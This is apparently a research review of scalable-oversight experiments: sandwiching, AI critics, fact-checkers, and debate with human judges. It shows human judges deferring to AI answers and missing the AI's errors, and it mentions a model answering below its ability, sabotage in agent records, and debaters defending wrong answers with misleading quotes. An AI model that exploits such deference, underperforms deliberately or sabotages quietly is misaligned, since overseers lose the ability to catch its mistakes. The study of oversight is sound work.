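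The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained on human ratings to be helpful in conversation. Participants saw the question beside a chat window. The model did not receive the question automatically, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could also press a reset button to wipe the model's memory of the conversation. For QuALITY, the model had the full text and participants could scroll through it. Participants picked an answer and one of five confidence levels before the interface showed them the correct answer.

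That last step has no counterpart in real oversight, where nobody has the answer to reveal. Bowman and colleagues included it because they wanted participants to find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Revealing the answers probably did not inflate the results much. Participants answered 100 questions with the model first and a different 100 alone afterwards, so any exam knowledge they picked up would have helped their unaided score. Practice with the model could help only the assisted score, but that score rose by just 0.7 points on average between the first and second half of the work.

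| Share of answers correct | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked once | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, no model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people voting, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the best-of-20 figures, the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times. A second model, trained to predict human preferences, chose the best attempt, and the first model based its answer on that attempt. The votes give more weight to more confident people.

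These figures come from only four people per task. A data-labelling company supplied five for each, and the researchers dropped one from each group. One of the two dropped had scored 84% on MMLU without help and the other 89% on QuALITY, both better than the model's best score. Sandwiching requires people who cannot do the task alone, so the decision is defensible, but it lowers the average unaided scores, which would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY with all five participants. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping these two also made it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help.

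The number of questions is a smaller worry. With 100 questions per condition, a score could easily be off by two to four points because one sample of questions happened to be easier. The gains over unaided people were 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY, so luck with the questions cannot explain them. But because the two conditions used different questions, no participant answered the same question both alone and with the model, so we can't tell which of the questions answered correctly with the model a person would have got right alone.

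How much the humans seem to have added depends on how hard the researchers tried to get good answers from the model alone. On MMLU, people using the model beat the model alone by 18.2 points when it answered once. The margin fell by nearly half, to 9.8 points, when the model had twenty attempts and a few solved examples. Participants also gave the model more chances, resetting the conversation twice per MMLU question on average.

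Voting corrects mistakes that different people make on different questions, but not a mistake that everyone has taken from the same assistant. On MMLU, voting added 8.8 points for people working alone and only 2.6 points for people with the model. The assistant may have led several participants to the same wrong answers, although there is also less to gain from voting when accuracy is already 75%. On QuALITY the pattern is reversed, with voting adding 1.4 points for people alone and 9.2 for people with the model.

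### How participants questioned the model

The participants' notes suggest that they did a fair amount of checking on QuALITY. They asked the model to quote the passage that contained the answer and then looked for the quotation in the story. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned a name or an object that they could search for.

On MMLU, participants had no text to check the model's answers against. They asked for definitions and specific facts before asking about the question as a whole, and one participant wrote that this helped them avoid being primed to believe a false answer. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, reset the conversation between questions and looked for contradictions. They learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning.

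Bowman and colleagues give an example in which this approach failed. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of subjects in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked about the styles in separate conversations, as the notes recommend. The assistant denied that it was laissez-faire and then that it was authoritarian, so the participant chose democratic. The correct answer was authoritarian. The assistant's replies were slightly inconsistent with each other, but both counted against the right answer, and someone who didn't already know the experiment had no way to tell that the replies were wrong.

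On MMLU, people also became more confident than their results justified. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Even when the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY. On QuALITY as a whole, confidence with the model (75%) was close to accuracy (77%), and much closer than it had been without the model.

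### Did they judge, or did they copy?

Recchia and colleagues counted the messages that participants sent before each answer. On MMLU, correct answers followed an average of 4.52 messages and wrong answers 5.60. Each additional message was associated with a 7% reduction in the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages, and participants who reset the conversation at least once were less likely to be right. The same pattern also appeared in a data set that Bowman's team had collected with a stronger model, where correct answers followed an average of 3.61 messages and wrong answers 5.80.

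Longer conversations did not end better, though one might have expected them to if the gain came from cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues think the pattern fits a simpler strategy, *know-or-defer*, in which people answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest.

Question difficulty could also explain these numbers, because people talk longer about hard questions and get them wrong more often. Each extra message might have improved the participant's chances on that question, even though longer conversations were more likely to end in a wrong answer. We can't tell from the second data set which explanation is right, because hard questions would have produced the same pattern there.

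The length of the conversations also fits badly with pure deference. Someone who defers needs to send only one message, or perhaps two, but participants averaged more than four even before correct answers. They may instead have asked many questions and then accepted whatever the model said. Message counts can't distinguish that strategy from careful checking.

QuALITY gives know-or-defer some support, because the number of messages was almost the same before correct and wrong answers (4.53 and 4.54). Recchia and colleagues explain that participants could not already know what happens in a story they had not read, so the strategy had little to offer. If long conversations were just a sign of hard questions, QuALITY should have shown the pattern too. But the five-minute limit may have hidden it, because participants could not keep going on the questions they found hardest.

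All four participants answered the same hundred questions, so a better test would compare their results on each question. If those who asked the assistant more did better, that would suggest the conversations helped. But the same question can be hard for one person and easy for another. Researchers could remove this problem by randomly limiting some participants to a single message.

### What know-or-defer would score

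Some arithmetic, which is an illustration and does not come from either research team, shows how far the strategy could go. Assume that on each MMLU question a person either knows the answer or guesses blindly among four options. If *k* is the share of questions they know, then

k + 0.25 × (1 − k) = 0.572

which gives k = 0.43. Now let them copy the model on the remaining 57% of questions, and let the model be right on 57.2% of those:

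0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

The strategy would score 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%. In the general formula for the judge's accuracy, a₁ is 1 and a₀ is 0.43, so the person corrects 43% of the model's mistakes without detecting any of them, because they never asked the model about those questions.

For QuALITY, the same steps give k = 0.31. The predicted score is then 72.0% if the model performs as it did when asked once, and 77.3% if it performs as it did with twenty attempts. The observed score of 76.8% lies between the two.

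The match on MMLU looks impressive, but it depends on the assumptions, and other assumptions are just as reasonable:

| Assumption | Predicted MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Blind guessing, and the model is equally good on questions the person does and doesn't know | 75.6% |
| As above, but participants get the best-of-20 accuracy out of the model | 80.4% |
| The model is right on 70% of the questions the person knows, and so on only 48% of the others | 70.1% |
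| People who don't know the answer can rule out some options and guess right 40% of the time | 69.5% |

The most doubtful assumption is independence, meaning that the model does as well on the questions a person doesn't know as on those they do. Facts that are obscure to people tend to be obscure to models too. Similarly, in the study by Jain and colleagues, the sentences that the AI got wrong were also harder for unaided people. If something similar held for MMLU, know-or-defer would have scored less than 75%, and the participants must have done something more useful than copying to make up the difference. The calculation also assumes that people can tell which answers they know. A participant who was sure of a wrong answer and never asked about it would lower the score further.

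Real judging could also have produced the observed total. Suppose a participant heard the model's answer to every question, kept 90% of its right answers and corrected 56% of its wrong ones after careful questioning. That person would also score about 75%. So without a record of each person's first answer, the totals cannot show what the participants did.

Bowman and colleagues take the team's advantage as initial evidence that the model was somewhat *misaligned*, meaning that it could have answered better than it did when simply asked. This follows only if the extra right answers came from the model rather than the participants, since otherwise the model may already have been doing its best. The model's QuALITY score is better evidence, because it rose from 59.2% to 66.9% with no participant involved.

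### Questions on which copying scores 75%

Recchia and colleagues' experiments on law, medicine and Lojban make deference easier to detect. They chose topics that few people know anything about, kept one correct and one wrong option for each question, and balanced the questions so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. Someone who always copied the model's original answer would therefore score 75%.

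The 192 participants in the first experiment chatted with GPT-3.5, which had earlier got exactly one of each person's four questions wrong. The researchers told them that the assistant was usually right but not always, and gave them the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants. People spent about seven minutes on each question and could not use the web. A random half also read two arguments that the model had written beforehand, one for each option. The researchers hoped this would counteract *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and believe information that supports what one already thinks.

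Participants without the two arguments scored 69%, clearly below the 75% they would have got by copying. Participants with the arguments scored 73%, which could not be distinguished from 75%. The preregistered tests also showed no overall advantage for the group with the arguments.

The published figures can be split by whether the model was right. The model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases, one for each participant. Oversight mattered most in these cases, but participants ended up with the right answer in only 72 of them (37.5%), which is worse than tossing a coin. To reach 71% overall, they must have been right in about 82% of the other 576 cases. Compared with someone who copied the model's answer every time, they gained 72 right answers and lost about 100.

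Even among the 72 gains, participants did not always catch a mistake. In 20 of those chats, the model itself had supported the right answer. In another 12, the participant chose the right option by accident, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or found out nothing useful. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from what it said.

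Know-or-defer would have done better than this. Before the conversation, participants were right 55% of the time, so with two options they knew the answer to about 10% of the questions. If they had answered those themselves and copied the model's answers to the rest, they would have scored 77.5%. This is evidence against the idea that people naturally adopt the strategy. But Bowman's participants answered a hundred questions with feedback after each, and people may need some practice to learn when their own answer is better than the model's.

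The most hopeful result is that, on questions the model got wrong, people who had read both opposing arguments were more accurate than those who had not. The researchers saw no matching loss on questions the model got right, but they had not planned this comparison. In their planned test, they measured whether the arguments widened the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, and found no effect. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general. They may have judged better or just become more sceptical, and an experiment with one wrong answer per person is too small to distinguish the two.

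Scepticism also had a drawback. Participants who saw no opposing arguments gave final probabilities that were closer to the truth on average, although they were no more accurate. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the participants' confidence in a model that happened to be right three times out of four, and warn that the result might not hold elsewhere. With a less accurate model, the same trust would have made their probabilities worse.

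The researchers also tested whether a model could use a good questioner's method. They showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation, told it to imitate the strategy and gave it 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. They had promised a reward for any conversation that raised this score by at least ten points. None did, although one participant's conversations came close, with 84.9%. That participant's exchanges were unusually long, which the researchers think mainly gave the model more room to reconsider its first answer. If so, the improvement came from the model's ability to correct itself, much as in the best-of-20 condition, and we learn little from it about how to judge a model's claims.

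### Twenty minutes of research

In the first experiment, people had nothing to check the model's claims against. The second included twenty minutes of web research per question. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 for each of 48 questions. Participants gave a probability for each option before they saw the AI's answer, again after reading it, and a third time after their research. GPT-4 had written the answers, which were fixed and were right on 75% of the questions. A random half of the participants also received six questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, it suggested looking up the words for "cry" and "scream".

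The suggestions did not help. Accuracy was 73% with them and 74% without. Given the size of the experiment and how much individual scores varied, the true difference on these 48 questions was probably within two points of the observed one, so a sizeable benefit is unlikely. In the first wave, which had 67 people, the suggestions seemed to lower accuracy from 74% to 72%. This difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and allowed more time, but that wave had only 39 people.

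The quality of the suggestions probably contributed to this. GPT-4 generated both the answers and the suggestions for where to look for mistakes. For the twelve questions it had answered wrongly, specialists judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority. After their research, people with the suggestions were just as drawn to GPT-4's wrong answers as people without them, and slightly less drawn to its right ones, so if anything the suggestions made right and wrong answers a little harder to tell apart.

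Participants became more confident in the AI's answer when they read it, which is reasonable if the AI is usually right. After doing their own research, they became more confident still, on average even when the answer was wrong, and this finding gave the work its title. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research did provide some information. Several participants told Recchia and colleagues that the AI must be right because they had found nothing that contradicted it. One admitted to not having come close to an answer and leaned towards the AI's because it was right more often than not.

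Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, and the participants' explanations support that interpretation. But some of the increase in confidence may have been reasonable. If twenty minutes of searching would normally turn up a mistake, then finding none is a good reason to become more confident. The participants' error would then be overestimating how much a layperson can find out about evidence law in twenty minutes. Web pages on these questions may also mislead everyone, including people who have never seen the AI's answer. To separate these possibilities, an experiment could show some participants an argument for the other option before they start their research. If they too became more confident in the option they had read about first, confirmation bias would be the best explanation.

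The spread of the scores is another sign that people relied on the AI. If everyone had copied its answers, everyone would have scored exactly 75%. The standard deviation between participants was 4 points in the group without suggestions, 6 points in the group with them, and 12 points among the ten people who had only web search. Two of these ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answer, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small, but its best members show that someone with a search engine could find many more of the right answers than the people with AI help did.

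Recchia and colleagues write that their null results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general, and that the bias they found might be weaker with expert judges or easier checks. They tested two simple forms of help on two-choice questions, but no stronger protocols such as debates over several rounds. Their participants were laypeople whose motivation varied, and the specialised topics may have been too hard for even well-directed research to succeed in the time allowed. The models are also old now. Newer ones might suggest better questions, but their mistakes could also be harder to find.

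### Deference as the bar to beat

In both experiments, people would have done at least as well by copying the model, and this is not unusual. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. The more recent experiments, from 2022 and 2023, did not clearly show an average loss.

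A protocol therefore has to beat deference before its advocates can claim that the judge contributes anything. For experiments like these, Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing new protocols with *open consultancy*, in which the assistant argues for whichever answer it chooses. They knew of no published test in which human judges assisted by a leading model had done better under another protocol than under open consultancy. Standard consultancy is a much easier baseline to beat, because deference scores only 50% there.

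Hiding the model's answer from the judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A judge deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be safe already knows what the model will say, and she may expect it to be right because it is right about most things. Recchia and colleagues call this an *implicit consultancy effect*. They suggest reproducing it on purpose by showing judges the model's answer before the protocol begins, then testing whether the protocol can still change their minds when the answer is wrong.

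Beating deference is also not enough by itself, because someone using know-or-defer can do that too. Where researchers have recorded people's unaided answers, they can estimate the know-or-defer score and use it as a second, higher bar. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, that bar would have been 77.5% instead of 75%. The difference between the two bars shrinks as models improve. With know-or-defer, someone who knows 43% of the answers, as in the MMLU calculation, gains 18 points over a model that is right 57% of the time, but only about 4 points over one that is right 90% of the time. Even 4 points is probably too high, because a model that good is likely to be right about most of what the person knows.

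## People checking AI output with an AI critic or fact-checker

Other experiments give people a finished piece of output, such as a summary, a program or a single sentence, and ask what is wrong with it. The output does not change as it would in a chat. An AI critic or fact-checker examines the same piece. Most of these studies compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, although the earliest did not test the AI alone.

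### Planted flaws in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models both to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They paid labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labellers worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit. With this help, labellers listed about 50% more flaws and found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without it.

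A longer list of flaws isn't necessarily better, because the labellers may have accepted criticisms that merely sounded plausible. The researchers therefore had people write some deliberately misleading summaries. Each writer recorded the flaw they had hidden and later checked whether the labellers had found it. Labellers working alone found 27% of the hidden flaws and those with help found 45%, each with a standard error of about five points.

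The writers also judged whether the labellers' criticisms were valid, and found that 71% were with help and 73% without. Labellers produced 0.96 valid criticisms per misleading summary with help and 0.62 without, so invalid ones must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39. The extra criticisms were nearly as sound as the rest, but a reader would also have had more invalid ones to deal with.

Most of the criticisms that the assisted labellers submitted came from the model, and the labellers edited only 15% of the ones they adopted. They adopted about as many as the unaided labellers found by themselves. Their lists were only about 50% longer than the unaided labellers' lists, so they must have written roughly half as many criticisms of their own as the unaided labellers did. The model may have already listed what they would have written, or they may have stopped looking sooner.

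The experiment can't show how much the labellers added, because it has no arm that scores the critic alone. If the eight criticisms shown covered the hidden flaw 45% of the time, a labeller could have matched the assisted score by adopting all of them. Doing so might have included more invalid criticisms, in which case the labellers contributed by filtering those out. Saunders and colleagues released the criticisms they showed, the ones labellers used and the intended flaws, so someone could still measure the labellers' contribution.

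Labellers may also have lacked information rather than judgement. The researchers told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, and chose long passages to increase the effect of the help. A criticism that mentioned an omitted event could direct a labeller to a paragraph they had skipped. Highlighting that paragraph without any criticism might have helped as much.

### What a model recognises and what it writes down

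The same work compares three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating (saying whether an answer has a flaw) and critiquing (describing the flaw so that a person can see it). A model that discriminates better than it generates can recognise some of its own bad answers. If it discriminates better than it critiques, it can tell that some answers are bad without being able to give a person a usable reason.

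Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Labellers found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the best models'. However, they found no clear sign that models' ability to write critiques catches up with their ability to tell good outputs from bad ones as models grow. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they don't express as criticism.

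A person who reads only the model's comments can't use anything the model detects but doesn't write down, so the model's own verdict of "flawed" or "not flawed" might be more accurate than the person's verdict after reading the comments. Experiments should therefore compare a team with two baselines, the critic's score for its verdicts and its score for its comments.

Later work on code suggests that verdicts aren't always better than written critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, their critic models still described the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

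### Bugs in code

McAleese and colleagues built their critic, CriticGPT, from a model in the GPT-4 family. To train it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as though they had caught it in a code review. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

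They tested the critic on inserted bugs it had not seen and on natural bugs that a human rater had already caught. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about fifty minutes on each program. In the team condition, the reviewer's form already contained the critic's comments, which the reviewer could keep, edit, delete or add to. Other contractors rated the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

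The critic alone caught many more inserted bugs than the reviewers did. On natural bugs, reviewers wrote much more comprehensive critiques with the critic than without it, meaning they missed fewer serious problems, but the team was no more comprehensive than the critic alone. Overall, raters preferred the critic's critiques to those of unaided reviewers 62.8% of the time, and preferred the team's critiques to those of unaided reviewers 60.4% of the time. Each figure is uncertain by at least two points, so there is no sign that adding a person made the critiques better overall.

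Adding a person did reduce false complaints. The critic alone invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people working alone did, and the team's rate was in between. Reviewers often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added new ones. So the critic found most of the problems, and the reviewers mainly removed complaints.

Removing complaints doesn't by itself require judgement, since deleting them at random would also leave fewer false ones, along with fewer true ones. The researchers had a good way to check for this, because they could control how much the critic commented on. Their procedure generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose one using a predicted quality score plus a bonus for each passage the critique commented on. A larger bonus produced critiques that caught more real problems but also raised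 more false ones. By varying the bonus, the researchers could plot the best trade-off between the two that the critic reached alone.

The team did better than this trade-off, producing more comprehensive critiques than the critic's with about as many false complaints. In signal detection terms, the reviewers distinguished some of the critic's true complaints from its false ones rather than just making it stricter. This is the judge's clearest contribution in the study. Part of it may come from running the code, which would reflect better evidence rather than more skill at spotting bugs.

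Catching more bugs also does not necessarily lead to better verdicts. In a separate test, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed its tests. They had twenty minutes to choose the right one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. This test used an early critic without the search procedure. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but spent little computation on each critique. Still, this test was their only direct measurement of whether people chose the right answer more often.

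Another of their results is weaker evidence for the critic than it appears. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless examples. But the 24% covers only examples the critic had picked out, which probably contained more real flaws, so the difference combines the critic's skill at choosing examples with its effect on the second raters. These examples also had no planted flaws to show whether the lower ratings were correct.

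### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

A person and an AI can also work separately, with a rule deciding whose verdict counts. Jain and colleagues tried this on their 1,918 sentences from a Google chatbot's answers. Specially trained raters had labelled the sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers' fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers accepted its verdict when more than 62% of its usable runs agreed on it. They gave the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people.

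Using the majority vote of unaided raters on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, from 87.7% for the AI alone. This 1.6-point gain is about 30 sentences. People were less accurate than the AI on the whole set, even by majority vote (80.6%), so the gain depends on giving them only the sentences where they were more accurate. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same data they used to measure the result, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

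The rule also limits how much people can improve accuracy. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept. Even if the raters had made no mistakes on the other 280, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%, because nobody would have checked the AI's confident errors.

The researchers then gave raters the AI's search results and selected quotations. Majority votes on the 280 sentences reached 84.5%, and overall accuracy rose two points to 91.3%. Practice may explain much of that gain, because the assisted raters came from a pool that included people who had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, where all groups came from the more experienced pool, the combination scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the evidence.

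### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

Before the pool had gained that experience, Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using a different group of people for each. The table shows three of these groups. One group saw everything except the AI's confidence. Its score on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong can be calculated approximately from the other two figures in its row.

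| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The unaided total of 67.3% comes from the study's statistical appendix and is consistent with the two numbers beside it, unlike the 69.3% in a chart caption.

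Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, the net gain was two or three points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The loss on the AI's mistakes, where oversight was most needed, was statistically clear and left raters less accurate than a coin toss.

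When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than unaided raters, but the difference could have been due to chance. The loss became statistically significant when the verdict came with a confidence score, and it was larger when the verdict came with quotations and reasoning. This is probably because the verdict gives raters an answer and the additional material makes that answer easier to believe.

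The confidence score was low on every one of these sentences, which should have made raters cautious. Yet raters who saw the full output with the score did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Perhaps they took a figure like 60% as a reason to agree, since it still means the AI is more likely right than wrong. The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate, but those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters on the AI's mistakes.

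When the AI shows quotations without a conclusion, the rater has to decide what they imply. The quotations may also be useful when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI can find the right web page and then misread it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of over-reliance can't separate these cases, since it sorts sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether each step was.

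The evidence for showing only quotations is weaker than it looks in the table. The improvement over no help had a p-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. The total was also not significantly higher than with most other forms of help. With the more experienced raters, quotations made no significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

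The best form of help also depends on which sentences people are given. With the full output, people gave about 7 more right verdicts per hundred than with quotations alone when the AI was right, and 19 fewer when it was wrong. If those rates held, the full output would lead to more right verdicts overall once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But on such sentences, accepting the AI's verdict without a human check would probably be more accurate still.

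### The ceiling set by complementary errors

Xu and colleagues tested whether combining verdicts would work as well outside fact-checking. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. They dropped 300 questions that GPT-5-mini answered almost perfectly and used 40% of the rest to set rules for choosing between the AI's answer and the human one. On the remaining 952, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, the majority vote of about three people scored 49.9%, and the best combination scored 69.3%.

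The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions. The researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. So the result is compatible with a small gain, no gain or a small loss.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. If this share holds for the 952 test questions, the remaining shares follow by subtraction:

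| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| AI wrong | 8.9% | 22.2% |

A rule that chooses between two answers can be right only when at least one of them is right. It can't do anything about the 22.2% of questions that both got wrong, and it doesn't need to do anything about the 41.0% that both got right. A perfect rule would therefore keep the AI's answer everywhere except on the 8.9%, and would score 68.9 + 8.9, or 77.8%. In the notation for splitting a judge's accuracy, where p is the AI's accuracy and a₀ is people's accuracy on the questions it gets wrong,

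largest possible gain over the AI = (1 − p) · a₀

Here 1 − p is 31.1% and a₀ is about 0.29, which gives the 8.9 points. If the AI's accuracy rose to 90% and people still got 29% of its mistakes right, the largest possible gain would be 2.9 points. It would be smaller still if the remaining mistakes were harder for people.

Actual rules gain much less than this because nobody knows in advance which questions belong to the 8.9%. Sending people a question from that group adds a right answer, while sending them one from the 27.9% loses one. A rule that sends people half of the first group therefore gains nothing overall if it also sends them 16% of the second.

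Xu and colleagues mainly used confidence to choose, and it didn't separate the two groups well. On the 122 test questions from the subset where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the people's majority vote scored 35.2% and the model scored 37.7%. By contrast, Jain's fact-checker was about 11 points less accurate than people on the sentences it was unsure about. On the three sets of questions about deception, the model's confidence had an AUC of about 0.50, so it didn't predict whether the model was right. If people are consulted only when the AI is unsure, these errors will be missed, because the AI is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

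The deception questions also need a stricter baseline than the AI's score. One set contains 106 records of AI agents at work, and 71 of them show successful sabotage, so someone who called every record suspicious would have been right 67% of the time. GPT-5-mini scored 59.4% on the full set, and people scored 42.2% on the part used for testing. Both probably approved too many of the sabotaged records. A warning that sabotage was common might have raised both scores without making either better at recognising it.

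Even the 8.9% may not all come from human knowledge. The researchers let the unaided participants use the web and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely only on AI. Some of the answers that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong may therefore have come from another model.

### What two suggested answers added

The ceiling applies to answers that are already fixed. Help that changes those answers can raise the ceiling by making people right on more of the questions the AI gets wrong. Xu and colleagues tried this using the two suggested answers that raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%.

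Of those 9.9 points, about 6.6 came from questions that the model's main answer got right and 3.3 from questions it got wrong. The 3.3 points don't necessarily show people catching errors, because the model's second suggestion may have been right when its main answer was wrong, and a person could gain by picking it without finding anything wrong with the first. To show what people added, the paper would need to report how often at least one suggestion was right and the score from picking between them at random. The researchers did notice that people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

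Most of the improvement disappears when several people vote:

| Accuracy on the 122 questions | No help | Two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| Majority vote | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| Perfect choice between the majority vote and the AI | 53.3% | 51.6% |

Voting added almost seven points for people without help and practically nothing for people with suggestions. Bowman and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU, probably also because people repeated mistakes made by the same assistant.

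The last row matters most for oversight. With suggestions, people were right more often, but the best possible combination of their majority vote with the AI's answer was slightly worse. More of their right answers were ones that the AI already had. When individual answers were used instead of the majority vote, the accuracy of the best possible combination rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. The suggestions may therefore have helped people correct the AI a little, but this isn't clear from 122 questions. The result shows that human accuracy can rise by ten points while the number of AI errors that people could correct hardly changes.

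The researchers also tested a different kind of help. They had GPT-5-mini divide each question into subtasks, gave people the subtasks it had low confidence on, and had it assemble the final answer. This raised people's majority-vote accuracy by 25 points on the questions about long texts but scored zero on the questions about deception, a failure that a combined score would hide. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model created subtasks about gardening but none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so the raters had no chance to answer that question.

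### Marking the error instead of the answer

Most of these uncertainties come from scoring only the final verdict. A person who rejects a faulty program because of a bug that isn't there gets the same credit as one who finds the real bug. With two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time. If one step in a twenty-step solution is wrong, a random guess finds it only 5% of the time, so picking the right step is much better evidence that the person understood the problem.

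*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides long worked solutions for such tests. Experts have marked the specific errors in some and confirmed that others are correct. The hidden flaws in the summaries and the inserted bugs in the code served a similar purpose. They also made human ratings more reliable. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on other qualities, such as whether it contained trivial objections.

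If individual errors are labeled, researchers can also score how the judge handles each complaint. Suppose a critic makes 100 complaints about a set of programs, of which 60 are true. The judge keeps 54 of the true complaints (90%) and 16 of the 40 false ones (40%), so her discrimination between complaints is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The share of true complaints has risen from 60% to 77%, although she has found no bug that the critic missed and has thrown away six true complaints. The final verdicts on the programs might not change at all, since a program with three real bugs still counts as faulty after she deletes one of the complaints about it.

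These labels have weaknesses too. Experts can overlook errors, so a valid complaint about an error they missed counts as false. Errors that people insert may differ from those that models make, as they did in the code study. Researchers also need to include correct solutions in the test, because a judge who complains about every step will find every marked error. A judge can copy an error's location from a critic as easily as a verdict, so researchers still have to measure how many of the marked errors the critic finds alone.

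## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The assistants in the chat and critique experiments were mostly trying to be right, so judges could reasonably agree with them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) made that strategy useless by assigning each assistant an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger version in which all the assistants were language models.

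### Hidden stories and assigned sides

Both teams took their questions from QuALITY, the test set of long stories that Bowman and colleagues used. They kept two options per question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and chose questions that most people get wrong after skimming the story but careful readers get right. The assistants have the whole story, while the judge sees only their speeches and the snippets they quote. Software checks each quotation against the text and marks the genuine ones, so an assistant can pick misleading lines but can't pass off invented ones.

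Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as both debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Her score was the logarithm of the probability she assigned to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. To do well, she had to report what she believed and stop once she was unlikely to learn much from another round. In consultancy, the single assistant had twice the space, so the limit on what the judge read per round was the same in both protocols.

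Khan and colleagues ran three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words under either protocol. To get more persuasive speeches, they had one model write several versions of each argument (sixteen in the main comparison of protocols) and another pick the one most likely to convince a judge.

Since a consultant defends the right answer half the time, the formula for the judge's accuracy becomes

accuracy = ½T + ½(1 − F)

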